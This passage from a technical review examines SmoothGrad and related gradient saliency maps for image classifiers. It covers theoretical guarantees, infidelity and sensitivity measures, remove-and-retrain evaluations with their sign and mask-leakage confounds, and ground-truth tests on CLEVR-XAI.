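*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a more theoretical argument against the raw gradient. The paper calls an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour of the model on other inputs that the prediction alone leaves open. The gradient of a linear function is informative, because the gradient and the prediction together determine the whole function. The paper proves that the gradient is completely uninformative if the function may have tiny wiggles, staying within some distance $\eta$ of a straight line. One can change such a function in a tiny region around $x$ to give it any gradient at $x$, without changing its values at a finite sample of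 other inputs.

The exact average over all noise does much better on the same functions. By the covariance form of the smoothed gradient, wiggles of height at most $\eta$ can move each entry of the SmoothGrad map by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\eta}{\sigma} \approx 0.8\,\frac{\eta}{\sigma}.$$

With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 0.15$, this is about 0.005, so the map recovers the slopes of the underlying line almost exactly. The argument for smoothing is correct if a network is close to linear over the range of the noise, apart from small wiggles.

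This guarantee doesn't extend to a map made from 50 copies. Günther and colleagues showed that any finite number of gradients is uninformative if the gradient can change arbitrarily fast. Gradients become informative once both their length and their rate of change are limited, but a user would have to learn those limits from a source other than the map. They studied tabular data and left images to later work.

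### A mark that averaging hides

It is easy to construct a network that relies on the kind of detail smoothing removes. Suppose every gazelle photograph in the training set came from a camera that sets one corner pixel, $x_1$, to a brightness near 0.5, and the network has learned this shortcut. Let $x_2$ be an ordinary pixel on the animal, and let the gazelle score be

$$S(x) = x_2 + 10\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|x_1-0.5|}{0.02}\right).$$

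A few ReLU units can compute this score exactly. For an image with $x_1 = 0.49$ and $x_2 = 0.6$, the gazelle score is 5.6. If a rival class always scores 2, changing the corner pixel $x_1$ from 0.49 to 0.53, which nobody would notice, lowers the gazelle score to 0.6 and makes the network predict the rival class.

The raw gradient is 500 for the corner pixel and 1 for the ordinary one. With $\sigma = 0.15$, the exact SmoothGrad values are 0.23 and 1, so the corner pixel, which decides the prediction, ranks second. The noise pushes the corner pixel out of its narrow range on about 89 percent of the copies, and on the rest the upward and downward slopes almost cancel. Averaging therefore removed a fluctuation that carried information about the decision.

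Checking the model's predictions on the noisy copies would reveal the problem. Only about 9 percent of the copies keep the gazelle label, so the smoothed model behaves differently from the original model. SmoothGrad-squared would also reveal the corner pixel, giving it a value of about 26,000, compared with 1 for the ordinary pixel.

A short SmoothGrad run would probably also reveal the shortcut, but only through Monte Carlo error. With 50 copies, about four runs in five give the corner pixel a value with a magnitude of at least 10 and an unpredictable sign. A longer run would remove this error, which is the only trace of the shortcut.

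This artificial example shows that a cleaner map can be a worse guide to the decision, but it doesn't show that trained networks often depend on such narrow ranges.

### Three questions about one prediction

People use sensitivity maps to answer at least three different questions:

- What would a tiny change to each pixel do to the score?
- What does a typical change of size $\sigma$ do?
- Which features does the prediction rest on?

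The raw gradient measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, and SmoothGrad measures how it responds to changes of size $\sigma$, using the slope of the best straight-line fit. To find out what a prediction depends on, one has to replace a feature and see how the output changes. The results for the camera example, with black as the replacement, are as follows.

| | Corner pixel | Ordinary pixel |
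|---|---|---|
| Slope for a tiny change | 500 | 1 |
| Average slope under noise of 0.15 | 0.23 | 1 |
| Fall in the score when the pixel turns black | 5 | 0.6 |

The raw gradient agrees with the replacement test here, but Smilkov and colleagues pointed out a common case in which it doesn't, where a feature matters a great deal but small changes to it no longer affect the score. For example, suppose the score is $\min(1, 10x)$ for a pixel between 0 and 1. At $x = 0.8$ the slope is 0, and at 15 percent noise the SmoothGrad value is also practically 0, yet turning the pixel black lowers the score from 1 to 0. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the pixel a value of 1, because its values must add up to this change in the score. Sarpong and Commey note that SmoothGrad generally lacks this property.

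The result of the replacement test also depends on the replacement value. Changing the corner pixel from 0.49 to 0.51 instead of to black leaves the score unchanged. Han and colleagues conclude from their no-free-lunch theorem that it is futile to look for the best explanation without first specifying a neighbourhood. They also propose a sanity check, which is that a method should exactly recover any model that is as simple as the explanation. The raw gradient and SmoothGrad both return the weights of a linear model, so both pass, and the check can't be used to choose between them.

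### Infidelity and sensitivity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues gave the strongest defence of smoothing in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (2019). They precisely defined a map's stability and faithfulness, and argued that the right amount of smoothing improves both.

Infidelity measures how badly a map predicts changes in the score. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the map for image $x$, and let $I$ be a random change that one subtracts from the image. Then

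$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, x) = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\Big(I\cdot\Phi(x) - \big(S(x)-S(x-I)\big)\Big)^2\right].$$

The first term is the change the map predicts, and the second is the actual change. For example, at 0 on the rippled line, the raw slope has lower infidelity than the heavily smoothed slope when $I = 0.01$, but higher infidelity when $I = 0.5$.

The choice of $I$ therefore determines what infidelity measures. Yeh and colleagues proved that as changes to single pixels shrink, the map with the lowest infidelity approaches the raw gradient. If $I$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the map with the lowest infidelity is the exact SmoothGrad map at that $\sigma$, which follows from the straight-line fit described earlier.

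Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the map within a distance $r$ of the image:

$$\mathrm{SENS}(\Phi, x, r) = \max_{\lVert y-x\rVert\le r}\lVert\Phi(y)-\Phi(x)\rVert.$$

Yeh and colleagues also proved a link between the two measures. If a map's predictions differ widely between two neighbouring images, but the score responds to the change $I$ in much the same way at both, at least one of the predictions must be wrong. A map that is much less stable than the score is therefore unfaithful somewhere nearby.

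### When smoothing lowers both

The max-sensitivity of a smoothed map is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original maps over the noisy copies, and this bound holds without special conditions.

The result for infidelity does need conditions. Let $z$ be a noisy copy, let $\Delta(z) = S(z) - S(z-I)$ be the true change there, and let $e(z) = I\cdot\Phi(z) - \Delta(x)$ be the error from using the copy's map to predict the change at $x$. Yeh and colleagues define two constants, each the largest value over all inputs:

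$$C_1 = \max_x\frac{\mathbb{E}_{I,z}\big[(\Delta(z)-\Delta(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{I,z}\big[e(z)^2\big]}, \qquad C_2 = \max_x\frac{\mathbb{E}_I\big[(\mathbb{E}_z\, e(z))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{I,z}\big[e(z)^2\big]}.$$

$C_1$ is small if the score responds to $I$ similarly at neighbouring images, compared with the size of the maps' errors. $C_2$ is small if the errors at different copies have opposite signs and cancel. The theorem says that the infidelity of the smoothed map is at most

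$$\frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}$$

times the average infidelity of the original maps over the copies. The paper allows $C_1$ up to $1/\sqrt2$, but the denominator is positive only if $C_1$ is below $1/4$. Smoothing is certain to help when $C_2 < 1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}$. If $C_1 = 0.04$, for example, $C_2$ must be below 0.6, so at least 40 percent of the squared error has to cancel.

In the camera example, the conditions fail for changes that move the corner pixel out of its range. Such a change strongly affects the score on the original image but has no effect on the score for most noisy copies, so $C_1$ is large.

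### What the experiments found

Yeh and colleagues tested 50 images from each of three datasets. Their version of SmoothGrad averaged gradients over 200 copies with uniform noise between -0.2 and 0.2 (a standard deviation of about 0.12). The arrows show the effect of smoothing, and lower is better for both measures.

| Base method and images | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, MNIST | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
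| Integrated Gradients, MNIST | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 |
| Gradient times input, MNIST | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 |
| Gradient times input, CIFAR-10 | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| Gradient times input, ImageNet | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |

In the top two rows, $I$ replaces the whole digit with a noisy black image, and the Integrated Gradients maps are not multiplied by the input. In the other rows, $I$ blacks out random squares. SmoothGrad is not the best possible map for either kind of change, so the definition didn't guarantee these improvements.

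The gains on handwritten digits were large. On ImageNet photographs, smoothing made the maps much more stable but reduced infidelity by only 4 percent. Smoothing didn't change the sensitivity of gradient times input on CIFAR-10 or the infidelity of Guided Backprop on ImageNet, although Yeh and colleagues say it improved both measures for every base method and dataset. They also rescaled each map to best fit the score changes before computing infidelity, so the results concern each map's pattern, not the size of its values.

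Smoothing also left much of the error. In the test with a noisy black image, the map designed to minimise infidelity scored 0.51, compared with 1.84 for SmoothGrad. Anyone who knows which change to the input matters can therefore do better by fitting a map to that change directly.

A small human study suggests that modest reductions in infidelity may not make maps much more useful to people. Yeh and colleagues trained two models to tell birds from frogs, one using the picture and the other a caption next to it. They asked 16 people to judge from the maps whether each model used the picture or the caption. SmoothGrad lowered infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but people's accuracy was only one answer out of 32 higher than with the raw gradient (50 versus 47 percent). With the map designed to minimise infidelity, they were right 88 percent of the time.

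### The two-variable example

Yeh and colleagues illustrate the benefit of smoothing with a function of two numbers. Let $k$ be $|a-b|$ rounded down to a whole number, and let

$$f(a,b) = \begin{cases}\max(a,b) - k/2 & \text{if } k \text{ is even,}\\ \min(a,b) + (k+1)/2 & \text{if } k \text{ is odd.}\end{cases}$$

At $(20,\ 11.9)$ the difference is 8.1, so $k = 8$, the value is $20 - 4 = 16$ and the gradient is $(1, 0)$. At $(20,\ 12.1)$ the difference is 7.9, so $k = 7$, the value is $12.1 + 4 = 16.1$ and the gradient is $(0, 1)$. The value changes by only 0.1, but the gradient switches from the first input to the second.

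Raising $b$ by 4 raises the function by 2 from either point. The raw gradient predicts no rise from the first point and a rise of 4 from the second. Yeh and colleagues report that smoothing with a uniform average over what they call an enormous ball gives a gradient close to $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ at both points, which predicts the correct rise of 2.

| $\sigma$ for each input | Average gradient at $(20,\ 11.9)$ | Average gradient at $(20,\ 12.1)$ |
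|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 0.1 | (0.76, 0.24) | (0.24, 0.76) |
| 0.2 | (0.64, 0.36) | (0.36, 0.64) |
| 0.5 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |

The gradient switches each time the difference between $a$ and $b$ passes a whole number. The averaging range has to be wide compared with the distance between switches, but it needn't cover the whole range of the inputs. Noise of 0.1 is as large as the distance from $b = 11.9$ to the next switch, but averaging over it still gives one input three times the weight of the other.

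The raw gradient predicts the effect of small changes more accurately. Raising $b$ from 11.9 to 11.95 doesn't change the function, as the gradient of 0 predicts, whereas the slope of 0.48 predicts a rise of 0.024. Yeh and colleagues call the raw gradient unfaithful here, but that is true only for changes large enough to cross the switches.

### Simplicity and faithfulness

Researchers have recently given more importance to what smoothing removes. In a 2025 study of complexity and faithfulness, Mehrpanah and colleagues claimed that the speckle comes from the function the network computes. To test this, they trained the same architectures with ReLU units and with smoother replacements. On all the datasets they tried, the smoother the units were, the less fine detail the raw gradient maps contained.

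They call the difference between the network's gradient and the gradient of the smoother model behind an explanation the "explanation gap":

$$\mathcal{G} = \int \lVert\nabla S(x)-\nabla\tilde S(x)\rVert^2\,dx,$$

where $\tilde S$ is the smoother model. In practice they measured the typical spatial frequency of each map and used the change from the raw gradient as a stand-in for the gap. Higher numbers mean more fine detail.

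| Network | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 |
| The same architecture, smoother units | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| ResNet50 | 0.263 | 0.247 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B16) | 0.222 | 0.221 |

By this measure, SmoothGrad changes the ReLU network's map considerably but barely changes the transformer's. How much smoothing discards seems to depend heavily on the network, so we may learn little about a transformer from a result for an old ReLU classifier.

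However, the gap is zero for the raw gradient by definition, so using it to measure faithfulness assumes that an explanation should describe tiny changes. The stand-in for the gap also ignores where the bright pixels are. Mehrpanah and colleagues count it as an advantage that shifting a map sideways doesn't change the measure, but a shifted map would highlight the wrong pixels. For SmoothGrad, one could estimate the gap directly, since both gradients are available.

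*What Makes a Good Explanation?* also describes a tension between simplicity and faithfulness, and cites work from 2020 in which smoothing gradient-based maps made them less faithful. This is compatible with the results of Yeh and colleagues because the effect of smoothing can vary. In their MNIST experiment with increasing radii, described earlier, a little smoothing helped but a lot did harm. The review mentions a proposal to compare explanations over the whole range from most faithful to simplest. For SmoothGrad, this would mean plotting infidelity against the noise level, for a change $I$ chosen in advance.

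Making the network itself smoother can also avoid the trade-off, because its raw gradient is then already easy to read. Yeh and colleagues found that averaging lowered infidelity only from 0.36 to 0.35 in an adversarially trained MNIST network. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reports that adversarial training concentrates saliency maps on fewer pixels but can make them less stable relative to the model's output. Blurring the network's internal feature maps during training restored the stability and kept most of the other benefits.

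Adding noise to the training images, as Smilkov and colleagues did, may not remove the fine detail from gradient maps. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that it had a negligible effect on the detail in theirs. When they trained their networks for longer, those with smoother units reached lower accuracy on validation images, which suggests that some of the sharp detail was helping the networks classify.

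## What removing pixels and retraining shows

ROAR, short for remove and retrain, deletes each image's highest-ranked pixels according to a map, trains a new network on the altered images and measures how far accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used it to compare SmoothGrad with its squared and variance versions in *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, an early version of their benchmark paper. Deleting SmoothGrad's top pixels lowered accuracy less than deleting pixels at random, while deleting those chosen by the other two versions lowered it far more. Much of SmoothGrad's poor result may come from how the test ranks pixels and what it puts in their place.

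### How the test works

1. Train a network, and compute a map of its predicted class for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels with the dataset's average colour, starting with the highest-ranked.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the map.

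The third step, retraining, takes a lot of compute, but without it a fall in accuracy is hard to interpret. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from about 77 percent to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on such images reached about 64 percent. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images, not from missing information. A reviewer of the paper also points to a toy dataset in which only 4 of 16 inputs mattered, where the test ranked the methods correctly with retraining but not without it.

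The main experiment used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Food-101 and Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs labelled by species. Each noise-averaged map used 15 noisy copies. The researchers deleted 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting. The experiment required 540 altered datasets and about 2,700 training runs, including a second test that kept the top pixels instead of deleting them.

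### The scores

The table gives test accuracy in percent after deleting the top 90 percent of pixels. The Sobel filter is a simple edge detector that doesn't use the network.

| Ranking | Food-101 | Birdsnap | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 84.54 | 66.65 | 76.68 |
| Random | 68.37 | 38.12 | 63.53 |
| Sobel filter | 69.58 | 44.33 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 78.36 | 56.08 | 66.75 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.14 | 65.02 | 70.10 |
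| SmoothGrad-squared | 8.34 | 12.40 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 15.69 | 9.23 | 10.41 |

At this setting, SmoothGrad is worse than random on all three datasets, and worse than the single gradient it averages. But with only 10 percent of the pixels deleted on ImageNet, it is slightly better than random (72.08 against 72.65, where lower is better). Noise averaging made the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients worse, but it improved Guided Backprop. Guided Backprop's score fell from 59.76 to 47.71 on Birdsnap and from 70.38 to 64.93 on ImageNet, although both scores are still worse than random.

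Fifteen noisy copies is also a small sample for averaging signed gradients, so the scores are for a SmoothGrad estimate that may differ a good deal from the exact gradient of the smoothed model.

Oddly, SmoothGrad's score also hardly depends on how much of the image is deleted. On Food-101, accuracy was 83.97 percent after deleting a tenth of the pixels and 83.14 percent after deleting nine tenths. On Birdsnap, it was 65.44 and 65.02 percent. A network trained on photographs missing 90 percent of their pixels shouldn't do almost as well as one trained on intact photographs, unless the remaining tenth is unusually informative or something else reveals the class.

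### Both ends of a signed ranking

Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed gradient and SmoothGrad values, so deleting the top 90 percent leaves the pixels with the most negative values rather than those closest to zero. Strongly negative values can also mark an object, as with the dark ball on a bright background. The two sides of an edge along an object's outline can have opposite signs, in which case a signed ranking deletes one side and leaves the other.

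The second test, keep and retrain, provides a check on this. It keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest, so higher accuracy indicates a better ranking. Keeping the top 10 percent of pixels and deleting the top 90 percent both leave a tenth of the image, but from opposite ends of the ranking.

| Pixels left in the image | Food-101 | Birdsnap | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth | 68.13 | 37.24 | 63.60 |
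| SmoothGrad, top tenth | 83.30 | 64.64 | 70.47 |
| SmoothGrad, bottom tenth | 83.14 | 65.02 | 70.10 |
| SmoothGrad-squared, top tenth | 73.05 | 55.32 | 63.25 |
| SmoothGrad-squared, bottom tenth | 8.34 | 12.40 | 11.09 |

Pixels from the top and bottom of the SmoothGrad ranking are almost equally useful to the new network, and both are much more useful than random pixels. Large negative values therefore probably mark informative pixels, just as large positive ones do. The bottom tenth of the squared ranking consists of pixels whose gradients were small on every noisy copy, and a network trained on them learns very little.

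Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, reached the same diagnosis, which they call the "Sign issue". They reproduced the main result on three smaller datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10), where the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random with 90 percent of the features deleted. When they ranked features by absolute value instead, accuracy after retraining in their Integrated Gradients example fell from above the random result to 6 percent below it.

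They also prove that a signed ranking can make the remaining features more informative than they were originally. Suppose gazelles and goats both have horns, and horns count towards "goat" and against "gazelle". The test deletes the horns from the goat photographs, where their values are positive, and leaves them in the gazelle photographs. Only gazelles have horns in the altered dataset, so the new network can use horns to identify gazelles with certainty.

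Cai and colleagues add that softmax can produce such negative values, because a feature that raises the gazelle score lowers the gazelle probability if it raises other scores more. This can't explain the 2018 results, because Hooker and colleagues differentiated the raw score.

### Why squaring one gradient isn't enough

Removing the sign does not fully explain SmoothGrad-squared's improvement, because squaring a single gradient also makes the ranking depend only on size but helps much less. When Hooker and colleagues squared the single gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop maps, all three improved, but only to slightly better than random. The largest gain they mention was 8.4 points, for Guided Backprop with 90 percent of pixels deleted. SmoothGrad-squared is about 60 points better than random on Food-101.

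A short calculation suggests that the rest comes from averaging the squares, which makes the map a much more reliable measure of how strongly each pixel's gradient fluctuates. Suppose the derivatives for two pixels are normally distributed around zero across the noisy copies, and the first pixel's standard deviation is twice the second's. Ranking the pixels by one squared derivative gets the order wrong about 30 percent of the time. Ranking them by the average of 15 squares gets it wrong about 0.5 percent of the time.

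Averaging the derivatives before taking the absolute value does not lower the error rate here. The average of 15 derivatives is still centred on zero, and both standard deviations shrink by the same factor, so the error rate stays at 30 percent. If the mean gradients are small compared with the fluctuations, the absolute value of a SmoothGrad map should therefore score about as well as a single squared gradient. Most of the scores for SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad match closely, which suggests that the means are small.

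Cai and colleagues ranked features by the absolute value of SmoothGrad, in a version of the test that needs less compute because it retrains only the network's last layer. They measured accuracy after deleting the top-ranked features and after keeping only those features, and compared each result with a random choice of features. Of their three methods, only Integrated Gradients clearly did better than random in both tests on all three datasets, with lower accuracy when its top features were deleted and higher accuracy when they were kept. Taking absolute values therefore did not make SmoothGrad consistently better than random, which fits the calculation, though they didn't include SmoothGrad-squared for comparison.

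### Reading the class from the mask

The new network's input shows which pixels are missing as well as the ones that remain. If the pattern of missing pixels, the mask, differs from class to class, the network can learn to recognise the mask.

A linear classifier with four pixels and two classes is enough to see how badly this can distort the scores. Let the score of class A be $w\cdot x$ and that of class B be $-w\cdot x$, with

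$$w = (3,\ 1,\ -1,\ -3).$$

SmoothGrad returns $w$ for every image the classifier assigns to A and $-w$ for every image it assigns to B. Deleting the top-ranked half of the pixels removes pixels 1 and 2 from the A images and pixels 3 and 4 from the B images. A new network can tell the classes apart from the position of the fill colour alone, so it matches the old network's accuracy without using any of the remaining pixel values. SmoothGrad-squared gives $(9, 1, 1, 9)$ for both classes, so deleting the top-ranked half removes pixels 1 and 4 from every image, and the mask no longer distinguishes the classes. ROAR would rate SmoothGrad as useless and SmoothGrad-squared as better, although the SmoothGrad map gives the classifier's exact weights.

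Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that real masks reveal the class too. They trained a ResNet-18 on black-and-white masks of CIFAR-10 images, without any colours from the images. With masks from noise-averaged Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on the full images. They also trained a small network to identify which pixels of an altered image had been filled in, and it made almost no mistakes when the fill colour was fixed.

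Leakage would explain why SmoothGrad's accuracy on Food-101 and Birdsnap stays flat. The mask for a test image comes from the original network's map of its own predicted class. A new network that can infer this prediction from the mask will score close to the original accuracy, however many pixels are removed. Leakage would also explain why the results for the top and bottom tenths are nearly equal, since the mask is about equally easy to read in both cases. We therefore can't separate the two explanations using the scores on these datasets. In the four-pixel example, the mask reveals the class because the ranking is signed, so the two explanations are the same.

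### A less revealing fill-in

Rong and colleagues then made the mask harder to see by setting each deleted pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours instead of a fixed colour. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6, and each diagonal one has a weight of 1/12. Where neighbours are missing too, this gives a system of linear equations to solve. They also added a little noise so that a network couldn't learn to spot the averages.

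The rankings below compare Integrated Gradients and its three noise-averaged versions, from best to worst. They apply when up to half of the pixels are deleted and the model is retrained.

| Fill-in | Deleting the highest-ranked first | Deleting the lowest-ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed colour | Plain, VarGrad, squared, SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad, plain, squared, VarGrad |
| Neighbour average | SmoothGrad, plain, squared, VarGrad | SmoothGrad, plain, squared, VarGrad |

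When a fixed colour replaces the removed pixels, SmoothGrad comes last in the test that removes the top pixels and first in the test that keeps them. Leakage would produce this result, because it raises accuracy in both tests, and high accuracy is a bad score in the first and a good score in the second. When the average of neighbouring pixels is used instead, SmoothGrad comes first in both tests, ahead of the squared version. The sign explanation can't account for that change by itself, because the fill-in doesn't affect which pixels are removed.

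Across all eight methods in the study, the rank correlation between the two orders of deletion rose from −0.01 to 0.61. Retraining also mattered much less. The method rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.84 when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the lowest-ranked were, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for the fixed colour. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called the result ROAD, for remove and debias. Testing one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 65 minutes with ROAR.

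This is the strongest evidence that the 2018 ranking of SmoothGrad below its squared version was partly an artefact. But the evidence comes from Integrated Gradients on images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the study didn't include the plain gradient as a base method. The order doesn't always hold, either. With Guided Backprop as the base, the squared version was among the best when ROAD deleted the highest-ranked pixels first.

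Filling in deleted pixels with the average of their neighbours has its own bias. Neighbouring CIFAR-10 pixels have a correlation of about 0.89, so the average restores much of the picture when the deleted pixels are scattered, but it can't restore the middle of a large solid hole. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) also points out that this method depends on properties of images and so doesn't carry over to other data. Cai and colleagues object that Integrated Gradients measures importance relative to its baseline, so a test that fills in something else tests a different kind of absence.

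### Scattered dots and whole objects

Random deletion is an easy baseline to beat for a map that highlights solid regions. Deleting 90 percent of a 224-by-224 photograph at random leaves about 5,000 scattered pixels, as many as in a 71-by-71 thumbnail, and they still show roughly what the whole scene looks like. SmoothGrad-squared tends to highlight whole objects, so deleting the 90 percent of pixels it ranks highest can leave only background.

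The keep-and-retrain scores fit this account. On ImageNet, keeping only the top tenth of pixels ranked by SmoothGrad-squared gives no better accuracy than keeping a random tenth (63.25 percent against 63.60), even though deleting the top 90 percent lowers accuracy sharply. A small solid piece of an object can contain the pixels the network responds to most and still be no easier to classify than pixels scattered across the whole scene.

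Reviewers of the paper by Hooker and colleagues suspected such a bias towards coarse maps and asked for a test with Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse by construction, or with every map reduced to patches of the same size. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later concluded that the geometry of the mask does confound ROAR scores, and advised against ranking methods by ROAR or ROAD scores alone. It recommended also reporting each map's total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values and so is low for smooth maps and high for speckled ones.

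Blurring a finished map could improve its score by joining scattered dots into solid patches, even though the blur adds no information about the network. A program that outlines objects without using the classifier would probably score well too. The obvious control would be to delete a solid region chosen without the network, such as a disc in the middle of the photograph. The 2018 experiment had two controls, random pixels and edges, and neither deletes a solid region.

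Solid holes can't easily explain all of SmoothGrad-squared's success. On Birdsnap, deleting the top-ranked tenth of its pixels reduced accuracy to 42.88 percent, compared with 60.11 percent for a random tenth. A hole that small probably leaves part of the bird visible in many photographs, so the map seems to find the parts that distinguish one species from another. On Food-101 the difference was slight, with 79.29 percent for the top tenth and 80.66 percent for a random tenth.

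### Whose behaviour the test measures

ROAR tests maps made from the original network by measuring the accuracy of new, retrained networks. One of the reviewers asked what would happen to a faithful map of a network that had learned a shortcut. For the gazelle classifier that depends on a camera's mark in one corner pixel, a faithful map ranks that pixel first. After ROAR deletes the pixel, the new network learns to recognise the animal instead and accuracy barely falls, so the map scores poorly even though it correctly identified what the original network used. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) makes the same objection, that retraining can make the network rely on parts of the image that the original ignored.

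More generally, ROAR tests whether a map marks everything in the image that could reveal the class. If a network has learned only one of several redundant clues, its map need not show the others. Cai and colleagues prefer keep and retrain for this reason. In the camera example, keeping the corner pixel would be enough for the new network to recognise gazelles, so the faithful map would pass.

Hooker and colleagues rejected keep and retrain as a weak test because the methods' scores were close together. The scores were closer than in ROAR, but the differences were not negligible. With a tenth of the pixels kept on Food-101, they ranged from about 67 to 83 percent, with SmoothGrad highest. Leakage is a more serious problem. It raises the accuracy of any method whose masks reveal the class, so SmoothGrad's lead in keep and retrain is no more trustworthy than its last place in ROAR.

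Cai and colleagues reduce the influence of the new network by fine-tuning only the last layer of the original one, so the earlier layers still respond to the features they learned before the deletion. With 10 percent of the training images and 10 percent of the usual training time, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. It should also limit leakage because the frozen layers can't learn to detect masks, although the last layer could still use any traces of the mask they pass on.

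### Later runs

Srinivas and Fleuret repeated ROAR on CIFAR-100 with a nine-layer VGG network. They included SmoothGrad-squared in the comparison because it had done so well in 2018. Their own method, FullGrad, reduced accuracy more than SmoothGrad-squared, Grad-CAM, the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. FullGrad takes absolute values in every convolutional layer, enlarges the resulting maps to the size of the image and adds them up. It may have done better because its explanations are better, but summing enlarged coarse maps also makes the result smooth, and critics of ROAR worry about smoothness.

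The usefulness of the sign depended on the task. FullGrad did worse on ROAR without the absolute values. It did better without them in a test that deletes pixels to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3, because that test requires knowing which pixels count for the 8 and against the 3.

On ImageNet, Cai and colleagues compared six methods using their last-layer tests. Noise-averaged Integrated Gradients did best on ResNet-50. On Swin, a vision transformer, plain Integrated Gradients was barely distinguishable from random, and noise averaging restored its performance. This result favours averaging more than anything in the 2018 tables, but it concerns Integrated Gradients, and the comparison again omits the squared version.

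Their explanation for the rescue is doubtful. They consider

$$f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$$

at the point $(1, 1)$ with the baseline $(0, 0)$. Integrated Gradients gives both inputs 0, because the two are equal all along the path and the slope there is 0. Cai and colleagues suggest that adding noise to the points on the path reveals the interaction between the inputs. But the slope for $x_1$ at a noisy point is $2(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2)$, which is positive as often as it is negative, so the exact average is still 0. Any nonzero value from a finite number of copies is Monte Carlo error. Averaging the squared slopes would reveal the interaction, since their mean is $8\sigma^2$ for both inputs.

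## Tests against known answers, randomized models and human users

ROAR tests a map of one network by training another. A more direct test keeps the original network and unaltered images, and compares the map with an answer known in advance. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* does this with computer-generated scenes. SmoothGrad did better there than the plain gradient, but mainly because the researchers tuned its settings on the benchmark itself.

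### Questions about one object

Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman and Wojciech Samek built CLEVR-XAI from 10,000 rendered scenes, each containing 3 to 10 solid shapes of various colours, sizes and materials. A network receives a scene and a question, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, and picks one of 28 answers. Each of the 39,761 simple questions is about a single object, and that object's pixels are the correct answer for the map. Different questions about the same scene have different targets, so a map can't score well just by outlining every object.

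The network answers 98.2 percent of the simple questions correctly, and the comparison leaves out the rest. Let $G$ be the set of pixels on the target object, $K$ their number and $R_k$ the map's value at pixel $k$, after combining the three colour channels into one positive number. The two scores are

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{k\in G} R_k}{\sum_{k} R_k}, \qquad \text{rank accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of the top } K \text{ pixels that lie in } G}{K}.$$

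Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total brightness that falls on the target object. Rank accuracy is the share of the brightest pixels that fall there, regardless of their exact values. The average target covers 428 of the 16,384 pixels, so an evenly grey map would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03, and a random ranking would have about the same rank accuracy.

| Method | Mass, target | Rank, target | Mass, all objects | Rank, all objects |
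|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Chance | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

SmoothGrad found the target better than the plain gradient by both scores, and VarGrad was generally no better than SmoothGrad. But layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than either with a single backward pass, while SmoothGrad used 300. When the task was to find any object rather than the right one, SmoothGrad had a rank accuracy of 0.34, below the plain gradient's 0.36.

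Object size also matters. For targets of more than 1,000 pixels, the gradient had higher mass accuracy than SmoothGrad (0.82 against 0.80), although SmoothGrad was still slightly ahead by rank (0.58 against 0.55). Noise averaging therefore helped mostly with small or partly hidden objects.

The scores also vary a great deal from one question to the next, so a user who sees one map can't tell whether it is accurate. SmoothGrad's mass accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.33 around its mean of 0.60. Arras and colleagues printed the maps for the three correctly answered questions on which the network was most confident. On these, SmoothGrad's mass accuracy was 0.03, 0.14 and 0.75, and the gradient's was 0.25, 0.10 and 0.85.

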